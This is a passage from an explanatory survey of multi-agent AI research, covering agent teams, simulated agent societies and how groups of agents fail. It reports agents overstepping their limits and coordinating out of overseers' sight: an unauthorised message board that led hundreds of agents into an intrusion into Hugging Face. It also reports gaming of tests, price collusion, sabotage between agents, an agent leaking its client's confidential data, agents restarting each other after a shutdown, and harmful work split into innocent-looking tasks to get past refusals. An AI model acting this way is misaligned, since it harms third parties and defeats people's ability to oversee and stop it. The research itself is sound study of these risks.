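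The team's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the freedom to choose where to look, which independent agents could also have had. The two methods found largely different flaws, with only 12 in common, so the team's much larger search missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found. Because the team's agents began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, Anthropic predicts that coordinated teams will eventually do better than uncoordinated ones, but the experiment doesn't yet show that they do. The results also depended heavily on the model, since a coordinated team running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

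Agents making a game depend on each other's work more than agents looking for flaws do, because the combat system has to fit the map, the characters and the interface. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents a forum, a shared repository and 12 hours to make an online fantasy game. Some teams got no particular structure, some got suggested departments such as programming and art, and some had a chief executive who assigned the work. The structure made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran at the wrong speed for people, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn.

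The teams failed in different ways depending on the model. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) and Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were added to the game. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. For both models, the share of pull requests added to the game fell steeply as the team grew from 10 agents to 80.

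Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes in, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. The researchers measured this with a score for code sharing. For each file an agent works on, they take the proportion that other agents wrote, then average these proportions, giving more weight to files in which the agent wrote a larger share. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another. Its score is

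(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18.

An agent that never shares a file scores 0. Only Claude Sonnet 5 combined a relatively high score with a high proportion of accepted changes. Its games were not good either, so getting agents to work on the same code was not enough to produce good games.

### What the successes have in common

The successful teams had work that many agents could do at once, though not always from the start. Compiling the Linux kernel was a single task until Carlini brought in GCC, and the Fermat project stalled until Prove2Me could show which statements needed a proof. Each team also kept its record of progress outside the agents' context windows, in a graph, a database or a repository. The game-makers had a repository and a forum too, but the parts of their work depended on one another in ways that kept changing.

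Checking seems to matter even more. Lean is almost perfectly reliable at checking proofs. The compiler's tests were good but incomplete, and the remaining defects included slow output and untidy code, which tests for correct results don't catch. For the games, the agents had no test for whether a person would enjoy playing. *Danus* tries a compromise for mathematics, in which workers share a graph of facts that the system has verified only informally. This allows long arguments without writing everything in Lean, but a mistake that gets past the check can spread to every proof that uses it.

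Separable work and a reliable checker still don't guarantee a result. OpenAI started its agents on all six open Millennium Prize Problems, and Lean could have checked a proof of any of them. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." The agents solved one, Navier–Stokes. OpenAI had moved agents away from the other five once that problem looked promising, so we can't tell how many of the five were beyond the team and how many needed more time.

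## Simulated, open and unplanned agent societies

A team of agents exists for a task that somebody has set. OpenAI could move agents from one mathematics problem to another because they had nothing else to do. In an agent society, the members outlast any single task, have aims or histories of their own, and develop roles or norms that nobody assigned. The difference is one of degree. For example, the 45 agents that searched for software flaws began to specialise without instructions, but they all still had the same job.

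### A simulated town and a simulated civilisation

The best-known early example is a small simulated town from 2023. Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google wrote a paragraph on the job, habits and relationships of each of its 25 inhabitants, then had a language model play them all for two simulated days. They called the inhabitants generative agents.

Each agent had a memory stream, a dated list in plain English of everything it had seen, heard or done. The list soon became too long for the context window, so before each decision the harness picked out the memories with the highest scores:

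score = recency + importance + relevance,

with each part scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Recency falls by half a per cent for every simulated hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. Importance is the model's own rating, from 1 for brushing one's teeth to 10 for a break-up. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation.

Suppose Isabella, who runs the café, is planning a party. Adding up recency, importance and relevance, the memory "Maria offered to help decorate" might score 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.9, while "wiped the counter", from a minute ago, might score 1.0 + 0.0 + 0.1 = 1.1. Maria's offer is more likely to enter the context window, although it is older. Two or three times a day, each agent also drew general conclusions from its recent memories and added them to the list.

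The researchers gave Isabella the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party and left the rest to the agents. She invited her customers, Maria helped decorate and invited Klaus, her crush, and by the end 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party. Five of the 12 invited agents came. Of the other seven, three said they were busy, and four had said they were interested but never added the party to their plans.

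Nobody scripted how the news would spread, but the researchers came up with the idea for the party, and the model's training data included many descriptions of parties. The agents were also unusually agreeable. Isabella, for example, rarely turned down a suggestion, even when it had nothing to do with her interests.

In 2024, the company Altera's Project Sid put much larger groups of agents into Minecraft. In one experiment, 30 agents shared the goal of building an efficient village, and over time some mostly farmed while others mined, explored or stood guard. These roles were less stable when the researchers switched off the part of the harness that inferred other agents' goals. In another experiment, agents paid a tax and could vote to change it, and they paid less after some agents campaigned against it.

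Here too the researchers designed much of the society. They wrote the original tax law and chose the campaigners. In a world of 500 agents, they assigned 20 to be priests of a joke religion, then measured its spread by counting the agents that used its vocabulary. This shows that talk about the religion spread, but not that agents converted to it.

### Conventions without a leader

Simpler experiments can study one feature of a society at a time. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances*, 2025) tested whether agents form conventions when nobody is in charge. A convention is an arbitrary choice that works because everyone else makes it too, such as which side of the road to drive on.

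Most of the groups had 24 agents running the same model. At each step, a program picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the choices and scores from its last five meetings. The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention a group.

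With all four models tested, the whole group ended up using one letter. Groups running on three of the models agreed by the fifteenth round, and those running on Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won far more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 chose each about half the time in their first meeting but favoured M by their third. An agent that had failed to match first with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed first with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this built up until M was more likely to win.

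The researchers then tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. In comparable experiments with people, about 25% of the group had to be committed to the new choice before everyone switched. For the language models, the figure ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was already using. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

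### Training data or group behaviour?

Experiments on conventions are famous, so the models' training data must include accounts of them. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may just have repeated what they had learned about such games. The researchers showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the rules resembled. Most identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat it, and many predicted that the players would settle on one choice. Barrie and Törnberg also object that a built-in rule in the simulation favours the last word that matched, which makes agreement unsurprising.

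The original researchers responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They asked models whether the game had two players or many, and every answer was two. A model that treated the game as having two players and stuck to its first successful letter would make it harder for a whole group to agree, since different pairs would begin with different letters. A model following a memorised script also would not give up an established convention when a few others used a different letter.

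Both sides are partly right. Llama 3.1 agents kept a letter 99% of the time after it had just worked and changed it 97% of the time after it failed. A much older mathematical model, with simple rules and no language model, produces nearly the same path to agreement. Agreement therefore needs only a couple of simple habits, which a language model could easily have picked up in training. The preference for M is much harder to explain this way, because no textbook describes groups of Llama agents preferring M.

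These preferences also change with group size, in ways that testing agents one at a time would not reveal. To make very large groups practical to study, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then ran simulations with those probabilities. When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups running Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and groups running GPT-4o and Llama on "his", although single agents differed very little. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay". Once a group was large enough, the same word won whenever the group reached agreement. The size required ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

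### Agreement among a thousand agents

In the naming experiments, each agent interacted with one other agent at a time and earned points when both chose the same name. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) removed the points and the agents' memory in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. The final version of the paper appeared in *Science Advances* in August 2026.

Every agent starts with one of two arbitrary options, A or B. One agent at a time sees a list of what all the others have chosen and chooses again. The prompt doesn't ask it to agree with anyone. Let

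m = (number choosing A − number choosing B) ÷ (number of agents).

For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chooses A was close to

P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh(βm)),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. The same formula describes atoms lining up in a magnet.

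If 30 of 50 agents have chosen A, then m is 0.2. The next agent chooses A 50% of the time if β = 0 and 60% of the time if β = 1, which matches A's current share. If β = 3, it chooses A 77% of the time, so the majority tends to grow. A lasting majority forms if β is above 1 but not if it is below. A group of N agents becomes unanimous in a reasonable time only if β is more than about (ln N) ÷ 2, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

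A larger group needs a stronger majority force to agree, but for most models the force weakens as the group grows, which limits the size of group that can agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still well above the level needed for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. When the researchers let 150 Llama agents split up after each failure to agree, they broke into smaller and smaller groups, and the small groups held together.

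The title's "beyond human scale" refers to the 150 to 300 relationships a person is thought to be able to maintain. The comparison is poor because these agents had no relationships and each could see everyone's choice in one list. They may have done little more than repeat the most common letter in the context window. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* quotes De Marzo as saying that the results "show a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks. The figure for GPT-4 Turbo is also less certain than it appears, because the researchers timed only one run with 1,000 agents. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

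Following the majority is harmless when the options are two random letters, but it can also lead models to wrong answers. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up study in which models compared the lengths of lines in pictures. They were always right alone, but began to give wrong answers when the prompt said that a group had done so. They conformed more to groups of "scientists" or "judges" than to groups of "kids" or "chatbots". In another study, a few stubborn agents moved a group of 50 to a position that its members would normally reject, and the group kept that position after the stubborn agents were gone.

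### AI Village

Experiments like these end after a few rounds. AI Village, which the research group AI Digest started in 2025, has kept agents from competing companies together for more than a year. Kozobarich, an outside observer, wrote about it in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The village began with four agents working two hours a day and has grown to 27 working eight hours a day. Each agent has its own computer and memory file, and they share a group chat, email and documents.

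People direct much of what happens. The organisers set a goal for one to three weeks at a time, such as opening online shops or reducing global poverty, and every few weeks the agents choose their own. An automatic message prompts agents that have stopped working. One goal was to write a role-playing game together. Each day, any agent that rolled a one on a virtual die became a saboteur and had to sneak a reference to an egg into the group's code without getting caught.

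In that game, the agents voted out GPT-5 after DeepSeek mistook GPT-5's untidy indentation for a secret message about eggs. They also voted out Claude Code, which had suffered a technical fault. When an organiser explained the fault the next day, the agents acknowledged the explanation but kept their decision, and one recorded in its memory that Claude Code had falsely claimed technical problems.

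The agents also developed a shared history, though an inaccurate one. They once spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist. When people told them so, they treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them, and a history of the village later described the episode as a "formative moment". An agent's memory file holds only summaries of earlier sessions, so a mistaken conclusion can remain long after the evidence for it is lost. The agents try to compensate by writing guides and lessons for their successors, but the successors seldom read them.

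TerraLingua, a simulated world in which agents could leave written artefacts, had a similar problem. Kozobarich reports that knowledge became more stable when later agents read, changed and combined what earlier ones had written, while artefacts that nobody used made little difference. When the researchers encouraged agents to create more, the agents did so but spent less effort finding resources, and the society became less stable.

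AI Village is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens, because it has no comparison group and the models, tools and goals keep changing.

### Moltbook

Moltbook was far more open. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in January 2026 as a social network where AI agents could post and people could only watch. Most members were personal assistants running on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and their owners had signed them up. Within days the site had, by its own count, 1.5 million agents. Some agents discussed whether they were conscious, some complained about their owners, and some founded a lobster-based religion called Crustafarianism.

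People soon turned out to have a large part in this. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 owners were behind the 1.5 million accounts, and that the site had no way to check whether a post came from an agent or a person. Owners could also tell their agents what to write.

Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to distinguish autonomous posts from human-directed ones by their timing. An OpenClaw agent left alone activates at regular intervals, so its posts should be evenly spaced, while an owner's instructions interrupt the pattern. Li traced six of the site's most famous episodes and found that none had begun with a clearly autonomous agent. Three came from accounts whose irregular timing pointed to human involvement, and the rest were mixed or had too few posts to tell. The method can't detect an owner who wrote strange instructions in advance and then left the agent alone,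 so it may understate human influence.

The agents also interacted less than one might expect from the numbers. David Holtz, who studied the site's first days, found that more than nine in ten comments received no reply and about a third of messages were exact copies of others. Another 2026 study, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that agents hardly changed what they wrote in response to one another and that no lasting leaders appeared. Despite its enormous population, Moltbook was barely a society by the definition used here.

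### The message board of July 2026

An unplanned group of agents came much closer. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. Each was supposed to work alone, and some had tasks that proved impossible. On 8 July, one agent set up a message board and asked for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents had joined. By 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

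These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes. The quoted messages are therefore more reliable than many of the counts.

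**How agents joined.** Most agents came across the board when they were stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198, out of 898, that none of the company's models had ever solved. New arrivals often reacted with excitement ("We've found other agents!"), gave themselves names and looked for something useful to do. Agents usually kept the same name, so others could ask for them, reply to them and remember what they had promised.

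The founder, PHASEONE10841, passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which called itself PHASEONE and a second name that METR withholds. The successor became a manager and sent out hundreds of assignments. "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything," it wrote. On 9 July, it seems to have issued nearly a fifth of all assignments on the board. Two days later, its share had fallen to about a twentieth because other coordinators had become more active. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with this manager.

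**How norms formed.** The spread of the mailbox custom can be traced almost from the beginning. On the evening of 9 July, one agent announced a place on the board for messages addressed to it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, had the same idea because the main board was too crowded. It told its neighbours, and some of them copied it. The next day, an agent from outside this circle inspected a mailbox, noted that "this new convention" would save reading, and made one that eventually received 124 entries.

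Agents also began to mark shared files with an owner and to write HOLD or VETO to tell others to wait or stop. In one case, an owner went silent when its file disappeared. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up what the group had done before, announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file. The owner later came back and thanked it. Another agent formally followed the same custom but allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, though at least one trusted a signature without checking it.

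The rules often failed. Agents overwrote one another's work, and some ignored requests to pause. Still, the agents had written the rules themselves, and the managers had taken on that role without being assigned it.

### Why they followed one another

On 11 July, one agent posted a way into Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed that it worked. Hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% took part, many after writing that the intrusion was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

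The agents' stated reasons for joining were mostly about the test, which suggests that they were not simply conforming. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Ninety-seven hoped to learn something about how the test was scored, and 89 were interested in solutions or records of other attempts. Twenty-five mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. Peers may also have had more influence than the labels suggest, since agents had learned on the board that Hugging Face was worth attacking.

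Other decisions are harder to explain by self-interest. Many agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some risked failing so that the rest could learn from the result. METR looked for agents that concentrated on their own tasks and left the general work to others, and noticed none. But the generosity was not always spontaneous. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left or little hope of passing, and pressed them to keep their promises. One wavering agent reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

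An agent with ethical doubts could also go ahead because a peer ordered it to. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it was about to do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then wrote GO and set a deadline of six minutes, and the first went ahead. Occasionally a peer restrained an agent instead. One agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked for "CONSENT or VETO". Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed. A few agents read the board and refused to take part. In all the transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered telling a person, and none that tried.

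OpenAI names four causes: a habit of gaining rewards by cheating, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents. It believes the communication began as a side effect of training models to work in teams. During earlier training runs, an agent would leave itself a note somewhere that other agents could also read, and one of them would find that it could write back. These contacts became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. An earlier board had existed since May, until OpenAI unknowingly wiped it while repairing an outage. Agents set up the new one within days.

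The rise during training fits OpenAI's explanation, but also a simpler one, in which agents learned to use anything that helped them pass, including each other. Anderson points out that this would be more worrying, because it could happen without any training in teamwork. He also suggests that the agents most likely to find the board were already looking for ways to cheat, which would make them easier to persuade than an average agent. OpenAI's report doesn't include the prompt the agents received, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, so outside readers can't judge how strongly the instructions encouraged the agents to keep trying.

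Other sources describe cases similar to the July board. Anderson cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that instances of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. *How good are slop-vestigators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions that researchers have since found another message board used by OpenAI agents on an obscure German wiki.

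## How groups of agents fail

The agents on the July message board worked together when each should have worked alone. The agents that made fantasy games had the opposite problem, because they shared a goal and still got in one another's way. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort such failures by whether the agents have the same goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate:

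- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Two agents repair the shop's invoice program, and one overwrites the other's work.
- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate. The transport department's agent and a bus manufacturer's agent break off their talks, although several prices would have suited both sides.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where they shouldn't. The agents of two manufacturers agree not to undercut each other.

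Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that can lead to any of these failures. Agents may have private information, or be unable to make credible promises. Small changes in which agents communicate with each other may have large effects, and agents that keep adapting to one another may set off feedback loops. Competition may favour ruthless agents, and a group may develop goals or abilities that no member has. Every connection between agents also gives attackers another way in.

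### Repeated steps and unchecked claims

The best-known study of miscoordination, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), analysed 150 records of agent teams at work and sorted the failures into 14 modes. A language model then looked for the same modes in more than 1,600 records from seven popular frameworks. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), the model's labels matched those of human experts 94% of the time. The agreement was still good after a correction for chance (0.77, where 1 is perfect), which is needed because a model can score well on rare failures by always answering "absent".

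| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Ignoring the task's instructions, stepping outside an assigned role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own reasoning |
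| Checking the result | Stopping too early, checking too little, checking wrongly |

Many of these failures can also happen with a single agent, which can repeat steps or announce success too soon. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) puts misalignment between agents at 32.3% of failures and withheld information at less than 1%. The second figure may be too low, since a fact that no agent mentions is easy to miss in a transcript.

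Some of the 14 failure modes are less common with stronger models. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) examines 310 runs of an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. The weakest model, GPT-OSS-120B, lost track of the conversation in 24% of runs, Kimi K2 in 7%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Failed runs with GPT-OSS-120B contained 5.3 different failure modes on average, compared with 2.6 for Gemini 3 Flash. But even Gemini often declared a problem solved without proper evidence, and did so much more in failed runs than in successful ones.

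These runs involved only one agent, so they can't show whether newer models misunderstand one another less. *Ask Your Advisor* provides some evidence that misunderstandings persist. In software repair, poor checking remained common, and agents often ignored another agent's advice when an external rule made them ask for it.

The 14 modes also leave out much of what goes wrong in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared the modes with failures that developers had reported on GitHub and found that 63% of the failures fit none of the 14. Many of the reports came from people building and maintaining agent systems, who run into problems that don't show up in conversations between agents.

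*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The agents worked for different people or companies, and none could finish the task alone. Each had its own documents and could look up the others in a directory. Whether a lead agent contacted anyone depended mostly on whether its instructions said that another agent had the missing documents. In one legal case, the lead agent wrote that it had not reviewed an expert's report "because not provided", but it had never asked for the report, which another agent in the directory had.

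The researchers found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. One lead agent relied on text that another agent said it had copied from websites, and wrote "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites. In another case, an agent wrongly said that it had no access to the web, and the rest of the group stopped trying to use it. AI agents did much of the labelling in this study and may have missed a few checks, but if checking were common, the study would probably have found some.

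### Why similar agents fail together

Agents that run the same model often make the same choice even when nobody suggests it. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic also ran a writing workshop in which several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although they could write about anything. When the company asked a group to make something impressive, more than half of the agents chose one of two programming projects, and those with similar projects ran into similar problems.

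When agents all make the same mistake, they can bring down a whole system. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 10% chance of making a certain bad decision. On average three will make it, however similar the agents are. If they decide independently, the chance that at least half make it is about one in 28 million. If they all decide alike, there is a 10% chance that all 30 make it. Testing one agent at a time would show the same 10% error rate in both cases. The formula for correlated errors describes the same problem for teams that vote.

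In another experiment, Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. An agent whose job is waiting can reasonably ask again soon, but a habit that helps one agent can be ruinous when every agent has it. Many of these agents wrote programs that asked 30 times a second, which flooded the system. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. A single such program sends 108,000 requests an hour, so it doesn't take many to cause a flood. Most of the 2.4 million requests were probably repeats for the same jobs.

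Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more than the laboratory agents did, because they will have different tasks, histories and models. The 18 agents might also have chosen different names if they had started a few minutes apart and could see which names were taken. A shared forum can help by letting agents agree on rules for using a system. But in a repeated game in which pairs of players do best by trusting each other, agents that could talk still all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which reduced everyone's reward.

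### When one member knows the deciding fact

A group of agents can also fail because its members know different things. Suppose the transport department asks four agents to choose between two bus manufacturers. All four know the same three advantages of the first manufacturer. The second has four advantages, but each agent knows only one of them, a different one in each case. Every agent sees the first manufacturer ahead by three to one, but if they pooled what they know, the second would win by four to three. If they voted before sharing this information, they would all choose the wrong manufacturer, and adding more voters would not help.

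Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) traces the test to Stasser and Titus and describes two habits that make it hard for people. Groups bring up facts everyone knows more often than facts only one member knows, and members tend to share whatever supports the option they already prefer. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of many such studies, which found that human groups given a hidden profile were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

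Anthropic tested groups of four agents on hidden profiles, tasks in which the facts needed to make the right choice are split among the members. The agents discussed cases about hiring, investment and buying property, then voted on each one. Groups of each model voted 400 times. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

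The models could therefore weigh the evidence once they had it, but the groups lacked a way to get a decisive fact from the member that had it to the members about to vote. If all the facts fit in one context window, the simplest remedy is to give them to one agent. But a company can't always do that, for example when the facts belong to different clients or fill thousands of pages.

Agents also have to press a point after they have made it. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) reports, from similar tests, that discussion helps less when agents keep their disagreement private. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that majorities and authorities often prevail over better evidence. In the study's simulations, the majority won even when the moderator had started out against it. When the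 researchers presented one agent as an authority, others dropped plans that met the required standards and adopted that agent's view.

Trusting other agents too readily is dangerous, as Anthropic's test of lying sources shows. An agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false one would sooner or later contradict an honest one, but nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when the liar lied often, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

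In both tests, one member disagrees with the rest. The others should listen to that member in the bus manufacturer test but stop listening to it in the scout test. Anthropic concludes that making agents generally more trusting or more sceptical would improve one result and worsen the other. However, Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can become better at telling the two situations apart. A careful agent could check the scouts' reports against one another, but an agent can't check a fact that only one colleague knows unless it can open the source.

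### Collusion over prices

In a market, people want sellers not to cooperate. Suppose three sellers offer identical goods that cost them 10 each. Every customer buys from the cheapest seller, and sellers that tie split the profit. Competition should push the price down to about 10. But if all three charge 15, each earns (15 − 10) ÷ 3 = 1.67 per round, or 16.7 over ten rounds. A seller that cuts its price to 14.99 earns 4.99 once. If the others then cut theirs to 10, it earns almost nothing in the next nine rounds. A seller that foresees this has a reason to keep its price at 15, even without any agreement.

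Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a game of this kind and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message one another privately, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they had no way to message one another, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public list of offers. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price in a perfectly competitive market, but that price would be close to 10.

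Huang and colleagues also looked at the price level in a game with the numbers above, counting a run as collusive if prices kept rising or stayed at 15 or more. With plain instructions, one run out of five was collusive. None were when the instructions advised sellers to value long-term returns, and three were when the instructions also gave the sellers a patient, reward-seeking personality. Five runs are too few to show which instructions matter. The sellers could send one another short messages in every round, so some of what the researchers call tacit collusion may have been closer to an agreement.

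Whether agents collude seems to depend on both their instructions and the model. In the markets that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, no buyers colluded unless a prompt encouraged it. With such a prompt, some models colluded in almost every market and others consistently refused. In Vending-Bench Arena, by contrast, several Claude models formed cartels when asked only to make money.

It is sometimes harder to say whether cooperation is a failure. Huang and colleagues had three agents, A, B and C, compete for time on one processor. Each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, but only 20 hours of processor time were cheap. An agent that had just finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. When this was free, A and C tended to move each other forward. C wrote, "By reciprocating, I solidify a powerful alliance." A and C finished their jobs but B didn't,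 and the researchers count this outcome as a failure.

That was unfair to B, but the alliance finished two jobs. If the agents had kept to the original queue, none would have finished, because each would have completed its first stage after 18 hours, and by then the second stage cost $600, which none of them could have afforded. When the researchers charged $80 for moving another agent forward, the alliance usually broke up early, and then only A finished.

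### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In its experiment on conflict, Anthropic used three copies of the same model, each on its own machine. Each copy had to rewrite the same program, on a fourth machine, in a different programming language. At most one could succeed, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, with a limit of four hours per run.

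All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. To protect their own work and sabotage that of the others, they locked one another out and wrote increasingly aggressive programs, some of them disguised. Each was only trying to finish an ordinary job, and nobody had told them to attack anyone, but each new countermeasure seemed to confirm that the others were hostile.

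Each run had one of four outcomes: one agent won by force, usually by taking away the others' access; all but one gave up; all three agreed on a solution, which counted as a truce; or the run was still unsettled after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were among the dozens left unsettled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

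In many of the truces, the agents removed their harmful code, explained that they had received contradictory instructions, apologised and asked for a person to decide. "I behaved badly," one Opus 4.8 agent wrote. But the 98% overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some runs one agent first locked the others out, leaving two agents unable to work until it gave them back their access. A more capable model can also use force more quickly.

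Agents can reach an agreement and still serve their clients badly. Shekkizhar and colleagues had agents negotiate contracts for buyers and sellers with different interests. In 73 of 175 valid agreements, other terms would have been better for one side without being worse for the other. In a dispute about a service failure, the two agents settled on $24,000, and the result passed all ten checks. But the supplier's agent had argued for that sum by revealing confidential information about the cause of the failure, a loss to its client that the checks didn't measure.

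### Can safe agents form an unsafe group?

Companies mostly train and test agents one at a time. Hammond and colleagues argue that this can't show that a group is safe. Agents that faithfully serve different users can still come into conflict. Errors that are tolerable in one agent can build up in a network, and a group may be able to do things that none of its members could. *The Ineliminable Anchor* makes a similar point about engineering accidents, which can happen even when every component works as intended.

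Anderson gives an example of a group of agents that did harm even though its members behaved well. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage. The hackers had Claude divide their campaign into small tasks that looked harmless, which other Claude agents then carried out. An agent that refuses every plainly harmful request can't stop such a plan if all the tasks it receives look harmless. Monitoring each agent separately can also miss the harm, which is visible only to someone who sees the tasks together.

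Anderson also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even when each agent in it is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct or stop it. This could happen if two agents whose job is to keep a service running each stop when told to, but also restart the other if it has stopped. Someone who stopped them one at a time would never get both to stay off.

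Huang and colleagues offer the broadest evidence, from simulations of 15 such risks. They found that prompt warnings against behaviour such as collusion or unfairness were often not enough when the agents still benefited from it and nothing in the environment prevented it. Agents with rigid roles did worst when their instructions were moderately ambiguous, because their own adjustments clashed with those roles. They followed clear instructions, and when instructions were very vague they worked out a division of labour themselves.

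The simulations show that these failures can happen but give little evidence of how often they will. Many conditions had only a few runs, and the researchers designed each scenario to make one failure possible.

Some of the evidence also supports the argument less well than it seems to. An agent that sabotages a colleague's work has itself behaved badly, so it isn't an example of a safe agent in an unsafe group. A test with a single agent and a simulated rival might have revealed that behaviour. The same is true of many agents in the attack on Hugging Face, which wrote that the intrusion was outside their task but took part anyway. The hidden profiles, the flooded queue and the divided espionage campaign are better examples, because in each an agent could act reasonably on what it knew and still contribute to a bad result.

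### Better models and better rules

Newer models do better on several of these tests. Mythos 5 shared decisive facts, resisted a lying source and made peace more reliably than its predecessors, so some failures may disappear without special effort. However, Anthropic doubts that intelligence is enough. It found that every model understood in the abstract that sources have their own interests and that a consensus can be wrong, but didn't act on this without a reminder.

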